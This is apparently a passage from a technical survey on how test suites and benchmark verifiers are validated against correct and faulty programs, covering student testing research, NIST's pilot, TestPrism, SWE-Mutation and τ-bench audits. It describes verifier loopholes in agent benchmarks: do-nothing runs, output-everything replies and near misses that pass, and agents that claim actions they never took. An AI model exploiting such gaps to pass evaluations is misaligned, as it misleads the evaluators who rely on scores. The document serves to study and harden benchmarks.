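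Examining the mutants that pass is the harder work. The original verifiers accepted about five mutants for every missing check, so presumably many of these mutants exposed the same gap. A smaller set might have found all 24 missing checks, but the builders couldn't know in advance which mutants they would need. They also had to decide whether each accepted mutant broke a rule or did something the rules allow.

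The same problem arose in *GateTruth* (2026) with tests for digital circuit designs. It generates mutants automatically and requires each task's tests to reject at least 95% of them. In 12 of its 60 tasks, the maintainer had to exclude some mutants by hand because they behaved like the original design. After the team expanded the generator, the tests for one task rejected only 43 of 46 mutants (93.5%) and no longer met the requirement.

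A percentage threshold is easier to apply than *GameLogicBench*'s requirement that the builder catch or explain every mutant, but it can hide an important gap in the tests. If a task has 40 mutants and only two break a particular rule, the tests can miss both and still catch 95% of the mutants.

Both benchmarks use many faulty programs per task. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI systems can write formal descriptions of what a program's results must satisfy. It uses mutants, which are programs with deliberately introduced faults, because collections of real bugs usually pair each corrected program with only one faulty version. It treats one as too few to measure how completely a description constrains the program.

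## Student and machine-written tests graded on known correct and faulty programs

Some teachers grade their students' test suites much as *POSTCONDBENCH* grades AI-written descriptions, using known correct and faulty programs as the answer key.

### Three test suites scored on four programs

Suppose students have to write tests for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The assignment doesn't say what should happen if the list is empty. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Executable Examples for Programming Problem Comprehension*, use this assignment to explain why one correct program is not enough for grading. Here are two correct programs and two faulty ones:

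```python
def correct_1(xs):            # raises an error on an empty list
    s, n = sorted(xs), len(xs)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2

def correct_2(xs):            # returns 0 for an empty list
    return correct_1(xs) if xs else 0

def mean(xs):                 # faulty: computes the average
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

def middle(xs):               # faulty: forgets to sort
    n = len(xs)
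    return (xs[(n - 1) // 2] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

Three students submit these suites:

```python
def weak(f):
    assert f([1, 2, 3]) == 2

def sound(f):
    assert f([1, 2, 6]) == 2      # the mean is 3
    assert f([2, 1, 3]) == 2      # the middle number is 1

def over_strict(f):
    sound(f)
    assert f([]) == 0             # not in the assignment
```

| Suite | correct_1 | correct_2 | mean | middle |
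|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | accepts | accepts | accepts (wrong) | accepts (wrong) |
| Over-strict | rejects (wrong) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Sound | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |

A teacher whose only correct program was `correct_2` would give the over-strict suite full marks, the same as the sound one.

The sound suite is sound only on these four programs. It has no test with a list of even length, so it would also accept a program that returns the lower of the two middle numbers instead of their average.

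### How often student programs were misjudged

Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2018), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measured the effect of relying on one correct program. They regraded four assignments from an introductory programming course, using three ways of deciding whether a student's program was correct:

- **Instructor only:** the program must pass the instructor's tests.
- **One reference:** it must also pass other students' suites, as long as those suites accept the instructor's own program.
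- **Several references:** as above, but a student's suite counts only if it accepts several correct programs, which the researchers wrote to differ where the assignment leaves a choice.

The table shows the share of student programs that each method labelled faulty.

| Assignment | Programs | Instructor only | One reference | Several references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocDiff | 91 | 34% | 98% | 46% |
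| Nile | 70 | 35% | 97% | 35% |
| Filesystem | 76 | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| MapReduce | 38 | 28% | 89% | 57% |

If the last column is right, the instructor's tests missed about half of the faulty MapReduce programs. The one-reference method rejected about three-quarters of the correct ones, and about 95% of the correct programs on DocDiff and Nile.

The false rejections came from tests that required behavior the assignment didn't specify. For example, an assignment might ask for a binary search tree, which stores smaller values to the left and larger ones to the right, without saying where equal values go. Students tend to test for whatever their own program does. If that matches the instructor's program, the suite passes the screening and then rejects the program of every classmate who made the other choice. A few such suites can cause many false rejections. On Nile, only 28% of the student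 suites passed the one-reference screening, but together with the instructor's tests they rejected 97% of the programs.

The last column is itself an estimate. It depends on the researchers' correct programs covering every legitimate difference, and it misses bugs that no trusted suite tests for. The Nile figure is especially weak evidence that the instructor's tests were thorough, because none of the student suites passed the stricter screening. The third method therefore used only the instructor's tests and was bound to give the same 35%. The researchers accepted or discarded whole suites, so one over-strict test excluded all of a student's good tests.

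Mislabelled programs also distort students' marks for testing. If the instructor's tests wrongly accept a program, a student whose tests correctly reject it appears to have made a mistake. On DocDiff, 63% of students caught at least one faulty program that the instructor's tests had missed, although the staff had refined those tests over several years.

### Wheats and chaffs

Researchers at Brown University call the correct programs "wheats" and the faulty ones "chaffs". A valid test suite accepts every wheat, and a thorough one rejects most or all chaffs.

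In 2018 Wrenn and Krishnamurthi introduced Examplar, an editor that runs students' tests on hidden correct programs (wheats) and faulty ones (chaffs) and reports how many of each the tests accepted or rejected. Students can use it to check their understanding of the task before they write any code. It hides the programs' outputs so that students can't use the wheats to look up answers.

They compared final test suites on five assignments with those from the previous year, when students didn't have Examplar:

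| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Final test suites | 320 | 269 |
| Invalid suites | 30.3% | 6.7% |
| Suites that accepted some wheats but not all | 14.4% | 1.1% |
| Average share of chaffs rejected | 89.2% | 91.0% |

With a single wheat, the verdict on 14.4% of the 2017 suites would have depended on which wheat the teacher had picked.

Invalid suites fell partly because students could check their suites against Examplar's wheats, and any suite that passed those was certain to pass the ones used in grading. The fall is therefore weaker evidence that students understood the tasks better. The share of correct programs rose from 63.2% to 68.2% across seven assignments, but this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.086).

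### How instructors choose chaffs

Students tend to keep writing tests until they have caught every chaff, so instructors show them only a few. *Reading Between the Lines* (Wrenn and Krishnamurthi, 2021) describes a 2020 course in which Examplar normally used four to six chaffs per assignment, while the final grading used 20 or more. The chaffs in Examplar represent misunderstandings of the task, and the larger set also includes ordinary coding errors.

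Instructors are poor at guessing what students will misunderstand. In *Making Hay from Wheats*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2022) sampled student tests that a correct program (a "wheat") had failed on two assignments, and identified 28 likely misunderstandings. The faulty programs written by staff ("chaffs") covered only three of them. Another nine staff chaffs matched nothing in the samples.

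A test that fails on the wheat, the correct program, can reveal a student's misunderstanding if it passes on a particular faulty program. For example, a student's test that expects the median of 1, 3, 2 to be 3 fails on the wheat, which returns 2, but passes on `middle`, which returns the middle element without sorting the list first.

In a follow-up, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure. They broke each assignment's correct program in 12 to 14 narrow ways and grouped the failing tests by which broken programs they agreed with. They then chose five or six chaffs per assignment, mostly from the largest groups, and skipped groups that consisted of typos.

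In DocDiff, for instance, the task is to score how much two documents overlap. One of its new chaffs treats "Walmart" and "walmart" as different words. Another always returns 0, which looks like a baseline but matched a real student belief that two documents don't overlap at all unless they are identical.

In 2022, 23.9% of the failing DocDiff tests agreed with one or two of the new chaffs, which suggests a specific diagnosis for each test. The year before, with the staff's chaffs, the share was 2.3%. The share also rose from 5.7% to 10.6% on Nile and from 4.6% to 11.7% on Filesystem. The practical maximum is about 30%, because most failing tests contain only typos and similar slips.

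Veit could choose his bad implementations in the same way, by looking at which mistakes real agents make in their failed runs.

Chaffs can also contain bugs. In an exercise on trees whose links run both ways, the staff wrote a chaff to represent the mistaken belief that one-way links are allowed. The chaff accidentally included a rule that excluded simple one-way trees, so it didn't match the students who held that belief. The 2022 study found the bug only because students had made that mistake in their examples.

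### When a student's tests assert too much

A test that fails a wheat (a known correct program) may be plainly wrong, or it may require behavior that the assignment doesn't specify. In the second case, the right repair depends on the assumption behind the test.

If the assignment doesn't cover the input, as with the empty list, the student should delete the test. If the input is legitimate but has several right answers, the student should keep the input and loosen the test. For example, the list 1, 1, 2, 2 has two modes, or most common values, and a valid test accepts either:

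```python
assert mode([1, 1, 2, 2]) in (1, 2)
```

Students often struggle to tell which repair they need. In their 2021 study of a course forum, Wrenn and Krishnamurthi found 58 posts about inputs that the assignment didn't cover and 60 about inputs with several right answers. One assignment asked students to rank tweets by relevance and left the order of ties open. At least six students wrongly blamed the input when Examplar rejected their tests, and one asked whether they could assume that ties never occur. A student who deletes such a test no longer checks ties and may then write a program that mishandles them.

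### Postconditions written by a language model

Language models now write tests too. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, warns that the assertions they generate can match the behavior of faulty code. Running such tests only on the code they came with wouldn't reveal the problem.

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, graded postconditions that models had written from a description of a function. They count a postcondition as correct if the reference satisfies it on every test input. But the condition `True` meets this standard for any program, so they also calculate

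score = faulty programs rejected / faulty programs tried

which gives `True` a score of 0. The faulty programs are a language model's own wrong attempts at the task. Endres and colleagues chose these because they thought mutants with one or two changed operators were too similar to the reference to represent real bugs.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote correct postconditions for up to 96% of the problems, and these rejected up to 81% of the faulty programs on average. In a separate experiment on real Java projects, model-written postconditions caught 64 historical bugs.

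Each problem had only one reference, which also settled any ambiguity in the description. One problem calls for a function that removes duplicates from a list, but the description doesn't specify whether to keep one copy of each. The reference removes every copy, so it turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4. A postcondition that requires one 2 to remain fits the description but counts as wrong.

### NIST's pilot

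The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) set up a pilot challenge in which AI systems write tests from a description of a function. It has 40 "simple" tasks, each with one function of at most 15 lines, and 10 "extended" tasks, each with one or two functions of at most 30 lines each. Every task has three hidden programs: a correct one, one with a seeded error, and one that lacks many of the checks for invalid types and values.

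NIST's sample task is a function that adds two integers and raises a TypeError, Python's error for unsuitable types, if either input is not an integer. The seeded error changes `x + y` to `x + 2*y`. The table shows how three possible tests perform:

| Program | `add(2, 3)` is 5 | `add("abc", 5)` raises TypeError | `add("abc", "def")` raises TypeError |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | pass |
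| Seeded error | fail | pass | pass |
| Missing checks | pass | pass | fail |

The sample suite in NIST's evaluation plan contains the first two tests, so it catches the seeded error but not the missing checks. Even without the checks, Python raises a TypeError when a program tries to add text to a number. But it can join two pieces of text, so the third test exposes the missing checks. The sample on NIST's *GenAI* page for the pilot uses the first and third tests and catches both faults.

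Line coverage doesn't distinguish the two suites, because both run every line of the correct program. (The plan gives 33% coverage for the first suite, apparently by mistake.)

A test suite earns credit on a task only if it passes on the correct program. NIST then reports the percentage of tasks on which the suite also catches the seeded error, catches both faults, or catches both and covers every line. A single wrong assertion loses all credit for the task, so a system that writes more tests may catch more faults but also risks scoring nothing.

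NIST scheduled preliminary results for September 2025 and, after a second round, March 2026. As of October 2026, NIST's programme page featured publications with results from an earlier text challenge but none from the code pilot.

NIST uses one correct program per task, so it has the same problem as the one-reference method. In Python, `True` is an integer equal to 1, but the correct version of `add` rejects it. A test that expects `add(True, 2)` to return 3 would therefore fail, although the description arguably allows that result. For the second round, NIST rewrote the descriptions to remove ambiguity about unusual inputs. The Brown researchers instead added correct programs that behave differently, which leaves the ambiguity in place but stops tests from depending on it.

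Unlike three-state calibration, the pilot has two bad programs and no baseline. Leaving out the baseline probably matters little, because a suite that always passes would miss both faults. The choice of faults matters more. The sample's seeded error gives a wrong answer whenever *y* is not zero, so almost any test that catches a baseline would catch it too. The program without type checks is closer to Veit's bad implementation, since it works on all valid inputs. But NIST's standard prompt contains the instruction "include tests for TypeError cases", which reveals the fault.

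Adding faulty programs would make the grading more demanding. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific programming, requires model-written tests to pass on the reference program and fail on selected incorrect ones. TestPrism goes further by using panels of correct and faulty programs written by agents.

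## TestPrism: the same tests tried on more correct and faulty programs

NIST's pilot graded each AI-written test suite on one correct program and two faulty ones. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used five correct programs and five faulty ones per task. This let the researchers measure how many suites look sound on one correct program but fail on a larger set.

The benchmark has 300 tasks from 17 existing coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench. An agent receives the original requirements, but it writes tests for the program instead of the program itself. It can't see the programs that will grade its tests:

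- the baseline, which is the task's initial code
- the reference solution from the source benchmark
- four valid alternatives
- five faulty programs.

Coding agents of varying ability wrote the alternatives and the faulty programs while trying to solve the original tasks, so the faults are mistakes that agents really make. The researchers allowed up to 30 attempts per task and dropped 297 of the 608 tasks because these attempts didn't produce enough varied programs of both kinds. The remaining tasks probably include few very easy or very hard ones.

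### The Joint Success Function

The main score gives a suite credit for a task only if its verdict on every program is right. For one task, let *a*(*p*) be 1 if the suite passes on program *p* and 0 otherwise, and let *r*(*p*) be 1 if it fails on *p* and 0 otherwise. Both are 0 if a timeout or similar error prevents a verdict.

```
task score = r(b) × a(g) × a(v1) × ... × a(v4) × r(x1) × ... × r(x5)

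Joint Success Function = average task score over all N tasks
```

Here *b* is the baseline, *g* the reference, *v1* to *v4* the valid alternatives and *x1* to *x5* the faulty programs. The Joint Success Function is the share of tasks where the suite fails on the baseline, passes on every correct program and fails on every faulty one.

Smaller panels of programs give two familiar rules:

| Panel, besides the baseline | Task score | Equivalent rule |
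|---|---|---|
| Reference | *r*(*b*) × *a*(*g*) | fail before the fix, pass after it |
| Reference and one faulty program | *r*(*b*) × *a*(*g*) × *r*(*x*) | three-state calibration |

The "fail before, pass after" rule is the usual standard for AI-written tests. The earlier benchmark *SWT-Bench* (2024) uses it to decide whether a set of tests reproduces a reported bug.

TestPrism closely but not exactly matches three-state calibration. Veit's bad implementation has to pass the visible tests, whereas a faulty program in TestPrism only has to fail at least one check in the source benchmark's verifier. Some of the faulty programs may therefore be so broken that almost any test would catch them.

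### More than half of the successes disappear

The researchers tested fourteen combinations of a model and agent software, most of them using software released by August 2026. The table shows the best combination from each of six model families.

| Model | Reference only | Valid alternatives accepted | Faulty programs rejected | Full panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.67% | 72.67% | 79.33% | 28.00% |
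| Kimi K3 | 56.67% | 63.67% | 83.00% | 24.67% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.67% | 77.00% | 66.00% | 23.67% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 54.00% | 61.33% | 86.00% | 23.33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.00% | 57.67% | 70.33% | 13.33% |
| GLM 5.3 | 43.00% | 50.33% | 86.33% | 11.33% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote test suites that met the "fail before, pass after" rule on 179 tasks. Only 84 of these suites also gave the right result on each of the other nine programs. Across all fourteen combinations, between 53% and 75% of the suites that met the rule gave a wrong result on at least one of the other programs.

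The two middle columns include every suite, even those that fail on the reference, so a suite that always fails gets a perfect score for rejecting faulty programs. This probably partly explains why GLM 5.3 has both the highest rejection rate in the table and the lowest acceptance rate.

### Growing the panel while the tests stay fixed

To find out how the score depends on the panel of programs used for grading, the researchers randomly chose 50 of the tasks and expanded each task's panel to the reference, seven valid alternatives and seven faulty programs. They kept the 300 test suites that the six agents in the table had already written and changed only the panels. Each score below is an average over all possible choices of the added programs.

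| Programs added to the reference | Joint success |
|---|---|
| None | 49.33% |
| Five valid | 38.10% |
| Seven valid | 37.33% |
| Five faulty | 30.49% |
| Seven faulty | 29.33% |
| Nine, alternating (five faulty, four valid) | 24.33% |
| Fourteen, alternating (seven of each) | 23.33% |

The score can only fall or stay the same as the panel grows, because each new program multiplies the task score by 1 if the suite classifies it correctly and by 0 if it doesn't. After one misclassification, the task score stays at 0 whatever programs are added later.

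A score on one panel therefore can't be compared with a score on a larger or harder one. The 28% result is for Claude Fable 5.1's tests on these ten programs per task, and a bigger panel might have given a lower figure. The small drop between five and seven additions suggests that more programs from the same source would not have lowered it much, but programs with different kinds of fault might have.

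The percentages also reveal how the suites failed. Of the 300 suites, 148 met the "fail before, pass after" rule. On the complete collection of programs, they divide as follows:

| Result on the fourteen added programs | Suites |
|---|---|
| All correct | 70 |
| Accepted a faulty program, but no false rejections | 42 |
| Rejected a valid alternative, but no false acceptances | 18 |
| Made both kinds of mistake | 18 |

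So 60 suites accepted a faulty program and 36 rejected a correct one, though a few of these may be runs that ended in an error. The TestPrism paper reports that five of the six agents reject faulty programs more often than they accept correct ones, and concludes that the agents have difficulty accepting correct programs. But among suites that pass the reference test, accepting a faulty program is more common than rejecting a correct one.

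The 18 suites that made only false rejections matter for three-state calibration. They rejected the baseline and all seven faulty programs and passed the reference, so their errors showed up only when they were run on a second correct program.

### What one faulty program would have caught

The score after adding one faulty program would show how well three-state calibration does on these suites. *TestPrism* plots this score but doesn't state the number. The other published numbers imply that it is between 33.0% and 43.7%, according to the following calculation, which is not in the paper.

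Of the 148 suites, 60 accept at least one of the seven faulty programs. If the researchers draw five of the seven at random, a suite that accepts only one faulty program has a 2 in 7 chance of going undetected, because that program may be one of the two left out. A suite that accepts two has a 1 in 21 chance, and one that accepts three or more is always detected. At the score of 30.49%, about 3.5 of the 60 suites go undetected on average. So at most 12 of them can have accepted only one faulty program, since 12 × 2/7 is about 3.4.

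The range above comes from trying every combination that fits these numbers. A randomly chosen faulty program would expose between 17 and 49 of the 60 suites on average, so at least 11 would go undetected. A carefully chosen program, like Veit's hand-written ones, might expose more.

### Two suites that pass the reference test and accept a wrong program

One suite tests a program that compares poker hands. An ace can count as low, so ace, 2, 3, 4, 5 is a straight, and a straight beats three of a kind. One of the faulty programs doesn't recognize this straight and treats it as a "high card" hand, the weakest type. Whether a test notices depends on the opposing hand:

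| Ace-low straight against | Correct winner | Faulty program's winner |
|---|---|---|
| King-high hand | straight | straight, because an ace beats a king |
| Three of a kind | straight | three of a kind |

The suite never compares an ace-low straight with three of a kind, so the faulty program passes. A suite could include the straight, run all the code that handles it and still miss the error if it compares the straight only with a weak hand.

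The other suite tests a program that extracts groups of brackets from a text. It includes unmatched brackets, which is the difficult case, but it checks only how many groups the program returns. The faulty program discards valid groups. A simplified example shows how the count can still be right:

```python
result = parse("()) (())")       # should be ["()", "(())"]
assert len(result) == 2          # also true of ["()", ")"]
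assert result == ["()", "(())"]  # would catch the fault
```

Both suites fail on the baseline and pass on the reference, so they meet the usual rule. Adding the faulty program to the panel makes each suite's score 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The poker suite needs another input. The bracket suite already has a suitable input but needs a stronger assertion.

To see how common such problems are, the researchers sampled 50 failed attempts from each of the six agents. They excluded 14 that had timed out, and two experts classified the other 286:

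| Cause | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap: the tests omit an input or a requirement | 99 | 34.6% |
| Faulty check: the assertion is too weak, wrong or too strict | 143 | 50.0% |
| Execution error: the test code itself doesn't work | 44 | 15.4% |

In one execution error, a suite stored the function under test on a Python class and called it through `self`. Python then passed the object as an extra first argument, so the call failed on every program, including the reference.

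The shares cover all failed attempts, including many that a single reference would have caught, so they don't show what the larger panel adds. The "faulty check" category also combines assertions that accept wrong programs with assertions that reject correct ones, and these two faults need opposite repairs.

### The labels come from the source benchmarks

TestPrism counts a program as valid if it passes every check in the source benchmark's verifier, and as faulty if it fails any of them. Mistakes in the verifier can therefore mislabel programs and distort the scores, as mislabelled programs distorted students' marks for testing. If the verifier misses a requirement, a thorough suite can score 0 for rejecting a "valid" program that breaks it, while a weaker suite that accepts the program can get full credit. If the verifier is too strict, it can label a correct program faulty, and a suite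 then loses credit for accepting that program.

Two experts reviewed each verifier for gaps and for requirements specific to the reference, and the researchers discarded 165 of 773 candidate tasks after this review and some automatic checks. Experts also reviewed SWE-bench Verified, but later studies found many weak tests in it.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs that pass a benchmark's verifier violate the task's requirements. For each passing program, an AI agent looked for a requirement the program might violate and wrote a test for it. The test had to pass on the reference and fail on the program. A second agent then checked that the task required the tested behavior.

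| Benchmark | Programs that passed | Found to break a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| All five benchmarks in the study | 4,487 | 34.4% |

SWE-bench Pro supplied 17 of TestPrism's tasks. If each of a panel's four valid alternatives independently had a 29.2% chance of being wrong, 75% of panels would contain at least one wrong program. At the rate for SWE-bench Verified, the figure would be 27%. These estimates are rough because the expert review may have removed the worst verifiers, and because agents often make the same mistake on the same task, which would concentrate the errors in fewer panels. Yao and colleagues also relied on language models to decide what each task required.

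Even so, some of the tasks probably have labels that no sound suite could match, so a perfect test writer might score well below 100%. *EngiWorld* avoids this problem because its labels come from the task requirements.

The choice of valid alternatives may have the opposite effect and make the scores too high. TestPrism selected them for differences in code structure, measured by comparing syntax trees. Like PROBE's rewritten fixes, such programs may all behave the same way and so fail to expose an over-strict test. Brown's wheats differ in behavior, so they check for over-strict tests more directly.

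### Other programs as an aid to writing tests

TestPrism also introduces TestHelix, a system that uses extra programs while it writes the tests. Several agents work separately on a task, and each produces a test suite and a repair of the code. TestHelix then runs each suite on the other agents' repairs. If a test fails on one of them, the test or the repair may be wrong, so a reviewer that can't see the repairs checks the test against the task's requirements.

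| Method | GPT 5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| One suite and repair | 20.33% | 21.67% |
| Three pairs, one suite chosen at random | 21.00% | 22.67% |
| Three pairs, checked against each other | 27.67% | 29.00% |
| Five pairs, checked against each other | 28.33% | 29.67% |
| Three pairs, checked, with an improved strategy | 32.33% | 33.33% |

All five methods had the same compute limit. Generating more test suites barely helped, but checking them against other repairs added more than six percentage points. That step also included the review and a chance to revise the tests, so the extra programs may not account for the whole gain.

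The improved strategy came from an automatic search on separate training tasks. The search optimized only for the "fail before, pass after" rule, because success on the full panel was too rare to guide it. The full-panel score still rose by more than four points.

### Two related benchmarks with one correct program

Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, used a rule close to three-state calibration. AI-written tests had to pass on the accepted fix and fail on every "bad patch", a plausible but wrong repair. Most of these patches were failed attempts by AI agents, and the researchers aimed for three per task. They reported how much the bad patches lowered the scores of two models:

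| Model and language | Accepted fix only | With bad patches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, C++ | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Java | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, C++ | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, Java | 7.8% | 1.3% |

OmniCode's rule doesn't require the tests to fail on the original code, so the left column may include tests that always pass. A baseline run would have caught those tests without any bad patches.

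*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) used mutants instead of failed attempts. Its 800 tasks are the 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 300 in nine other programming languages. Claude Sonnet 4 made 2,636 mutants by introducing faults into the accepted fixes. Each mutant had to compile and fail at least one of the tests that the accepted fix had made pass.

The researchers then had a model write ten test suites per task and kept only the harder mutants, those that more than three of the suites failed to detect.

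SWE-Mutation reports two main measures. The verified reproduction rate is the share of tasks on which a suite meets the "fail before, pass after" rule. The detection rate is the share of mutants on which the suites fail. These are the results for three of the seven models when they wrote Python tests from scratch with Claude Code as the agent software:

| Model | Reproduction rate | Detection rate |
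|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (best) | 40.40% | 71.71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.40% | 39.09% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.20% | 28.73% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for DeepSeek-V3.1 (10.20% and 36.15%), which come from simpler agent software. All these models are old by late 2026, so the results are more useful for comparing mutants than for judging what current models can do.

On average, the seven models' tests caught 71.04% of mutants made by simple rules, such as changing an operator, but only 39.81% of those made by the agent. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent's mutants are more realistic and expose weaknesses that simple ones don't. However, part of the difference comes from how they selected the mutants, because they kept the agent's for being hard to catch and chose the simple ones at random.

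The two measures can't be combined into a joint score. A suite could detect every mutant by failing on everything, and the definition of the detection rate doesn't include whether the suite passes on the accepted fix. The benchmark also has no valid alternative fixes, so an over-strict suite isn't penalized as long as it passes on the accepted one.

Some of the mutants may even meet the contract. One of the mutation strategies changes the wording of an error message, as in this example from the paper:

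```python
raise NotFound("Resource not found")                 # original
raise NotFound("The requested item does not exist")  # mutant
```

The mutant counts as faulty if one of the original tests requires the message's exact wording. Unless the issue specifies that wording, a suite is right to accept either message, but SWE-Mutation records this as a missed fault.

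## Verifiers for agent tasks: doing nothing, near misses and other correct routes

TestPrism's tests checked programs, which a tester can run again on any input. An agent that changes a customer's flight leaves only a record of what it did, and the verifier has to check that single attempt. Three-state calibration still works for agent tasks. The failing baseline is a no-op run, in which the agent does nothing. The plausible wrong implementation is a near miss, such as a run that skips one required step, and the correct one is the benchmark's reference solution.

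### How a verifier judges a customer-service task

τ-bench is a widely used benchmark of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, follows a company policy and calls tools that read or change a database. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which examines how realistic these simulated customers are, gives the rule for success. The final database must be identical to the one correct outcome, and the agent's messages must include any required information, which the verifier finds by searching for exact pieces of text.

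The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), can use more kinds of evidence. A task can also require certain tool calls, certain conditions in the final state, or a fact about the conversation that a language model judges. Each task uses only some of these checks.

### When the correct answer is to change nothing

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the one it started with. Here are four possible runs, with the verdict of a verifier that only compares databases:

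| Run | Final database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent explains the rule and refuses | unchanged | pass |
| The agent does nothing | unchanged | pass (wrong) |
| The agent promises a refund but doesn't issue it | unchanged | pass (wrong) |
| The agent issues the refund | changed | fail |

The comparison catches an agent that gives in to a request it should refuse, which is probably the mistake the task's designer had in mind. But it can't distinguish a proper refusal from silence or a false promise, because it checks only that the agent left alone what it shouldn't change, like a sorting test that checks only that the original list is unmodified.

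*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench. An agent that output all the data passed 40% and 9.6%. Some tasks require only a short piece of text such as "4", which a long enough reply is almost certain to contain.

The fault persists in τ²-bench. *Veritas*, which describes a system that generates verifiers, reports an audit of 146 of the benchmark's airline and banking tasks. In 24 of them, all airline tasks, the reference solution never changes the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. One of the 24 also requires the agent to give some information in its messages, but doing nothing earns full marks on the other 23. Barres and colleagues list 50 airline tasks, so if that number still holds, a do-nothing agent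 would score at least 46% on them.

Designers can avoid the problem by requiring a correct refusal to leave a record. In Veit's PRIVACY task, a program that declines to delete an account under legal hold must queue the request with the status "held", so a program that does nothing fails. τ²-bench could instead use a language model to judge whether the agent explained its refusal. It has a check of this kind, but according to the audit, no task counts it toward the score.

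### Near misses in τ²-bench

For each task, the Veritas team made near misses from the reference solution by removing one step or changing one value to a neighboring value. They also made two correct variants by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup. They then ran every attempt through the official verifier.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Every verdict is correct | 89 |
| Rejects the no-op run but accepts at least one near miss | 33 |
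| Database comparison accepts the no-op run | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the verifier caught an average of 53% of the near misses. A tester who ran only the reference and the no-op would have approved all 33.

The 33 is less certain than the 24, because it depends on whether the accepted near misses were really wrong. If the missing step only looked something up, the database would still be correct, and the customer might be just as well served. The researchers reviewed every unexpected verdict by hand, but they don't describe the near misses that passed.

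No task's verifier rejected a correct variant. This is only weak evidence that the verifiers accept other correct routes, because the extra lookup in these variants doesn't change the database, so they were bound to pass the comparison. A harder test would be a correct run that ends in a different database state. Barres and colleagues write that the original τ-bench relied on carefully written instructions to ensure a "single, solvable path", which leaves little room for such runs.

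The audit didn't include τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which were tested against partial solutions from the start. Each task begins with one or more faults, such as a phone in airplane mode, and a program confirms that the task counts as solved only after every repair has been made. An agent therefore can't pass by doing nothing or by stopping one repair early.

In one of the banking tasks, a near miss can distinguish two verifiers that otherwise agree. A customer asks whether she qualifies for a rebate on her credit card's annual fee. The agent has to verify her identity, check her transactions, answer her question and leave her application for another card in the database. The near miss is a copy of a successful run without the call that records the identity check.

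The Veritas team compared the official verifier with two written by AI agents. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, wrote one without extra help. Veritas, which adds instructions and background rules to OpenCode, wrote the other.

| Run | Official | OpenCode alone | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run | pass | pass | pass |
| Identity check not recorded | fail | pass (wrong) | fail |
| No-op run | fail | fail | fail |

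OpenCode's verifier accepts either a new record in the database or a conversation in which the agent asks for identity details and the customer gives them. The near miss contains that conversation, so the verifier accepts it. Veritas tells the coding agent to base the verdict on the database whenever it can, because an agent can easily claim to have done something without doing it.

### The five gates

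The researchers needed reliable verdicts to compare generated verifiers against, so they put the official verifiers and their sets of attempts through up to five checks, which they call gates. They ran all five on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified:

- **G1:** The verifier accepts the reference solution.
- **G2:** It accepts some attempts and rejects others, so it doesn't always give the same verdict.
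- **G3:** If someone deletes one of its checks, the verdict on at least one attempt changes.
- **G4:** When a verdict contradicts the intended label, a person decides whether the attempt or the verifier is at fault.
- **G5:** Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

G3 is the least familiar of these. In most of the earlier cases, testers damaged a correct program to see whether the tests would notice. Here they damage the verifier to see whether the attempts would reveal it. Suppose an agent has to change the address on order 1 and leave order 2 alone:

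```python
def verify(before, after):
    address_ok = after["order_1"] == "12 Elm St"
    others_ok = after["order_2"] == before["order_2"]
    return address_ok and others_ok
```

The table shows what happens when someone deletes each check in turn:

| Attempt | Complete verifier | Without `address_ok` | Without `others_ok` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | pass | pass | pass |
| No-op run | fail | pass | fail |
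| Sends order 1 to 13 Elm St | fail | pass | fail |
| Correct address, but also changes order 2 | fail | fail | pass |

Deleting `others_ok` doesn't change the verdict on any of the first three attempts, so they provide no evidence that the check works. The last attempt fails only that check, so deleting the check changes its verdict from fail to pass.

Veit's three programs for the AUTHZ task would not pass this gate, because his bad implementation would still fail two hidden checks if someone deleted the third. Adding a model's program that failed only the field-level check would have shown when that check was deleted. But G3 can't reveal that a check is missing if nobody wrote it, because there is nothing to delete.

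G4 is most clearly useful on two other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, where agents work in a command-line environment. The researchers ran only G1, G2 and G4 on these. They damaged the reference solutions by cutting their scripts short or corrupting an output file, and the official tests accepted 90 of the 279 damaged versions. Of those 90, 33 had the same effect as the reference, for instance because the cut removed only a line that printed a message. The researchers reviewed the other 57 by hand. In total, 75 of the 90 met every requirement and 15 were wrong, so counting all 90 as false acceptances would have overstated the number sixfold.

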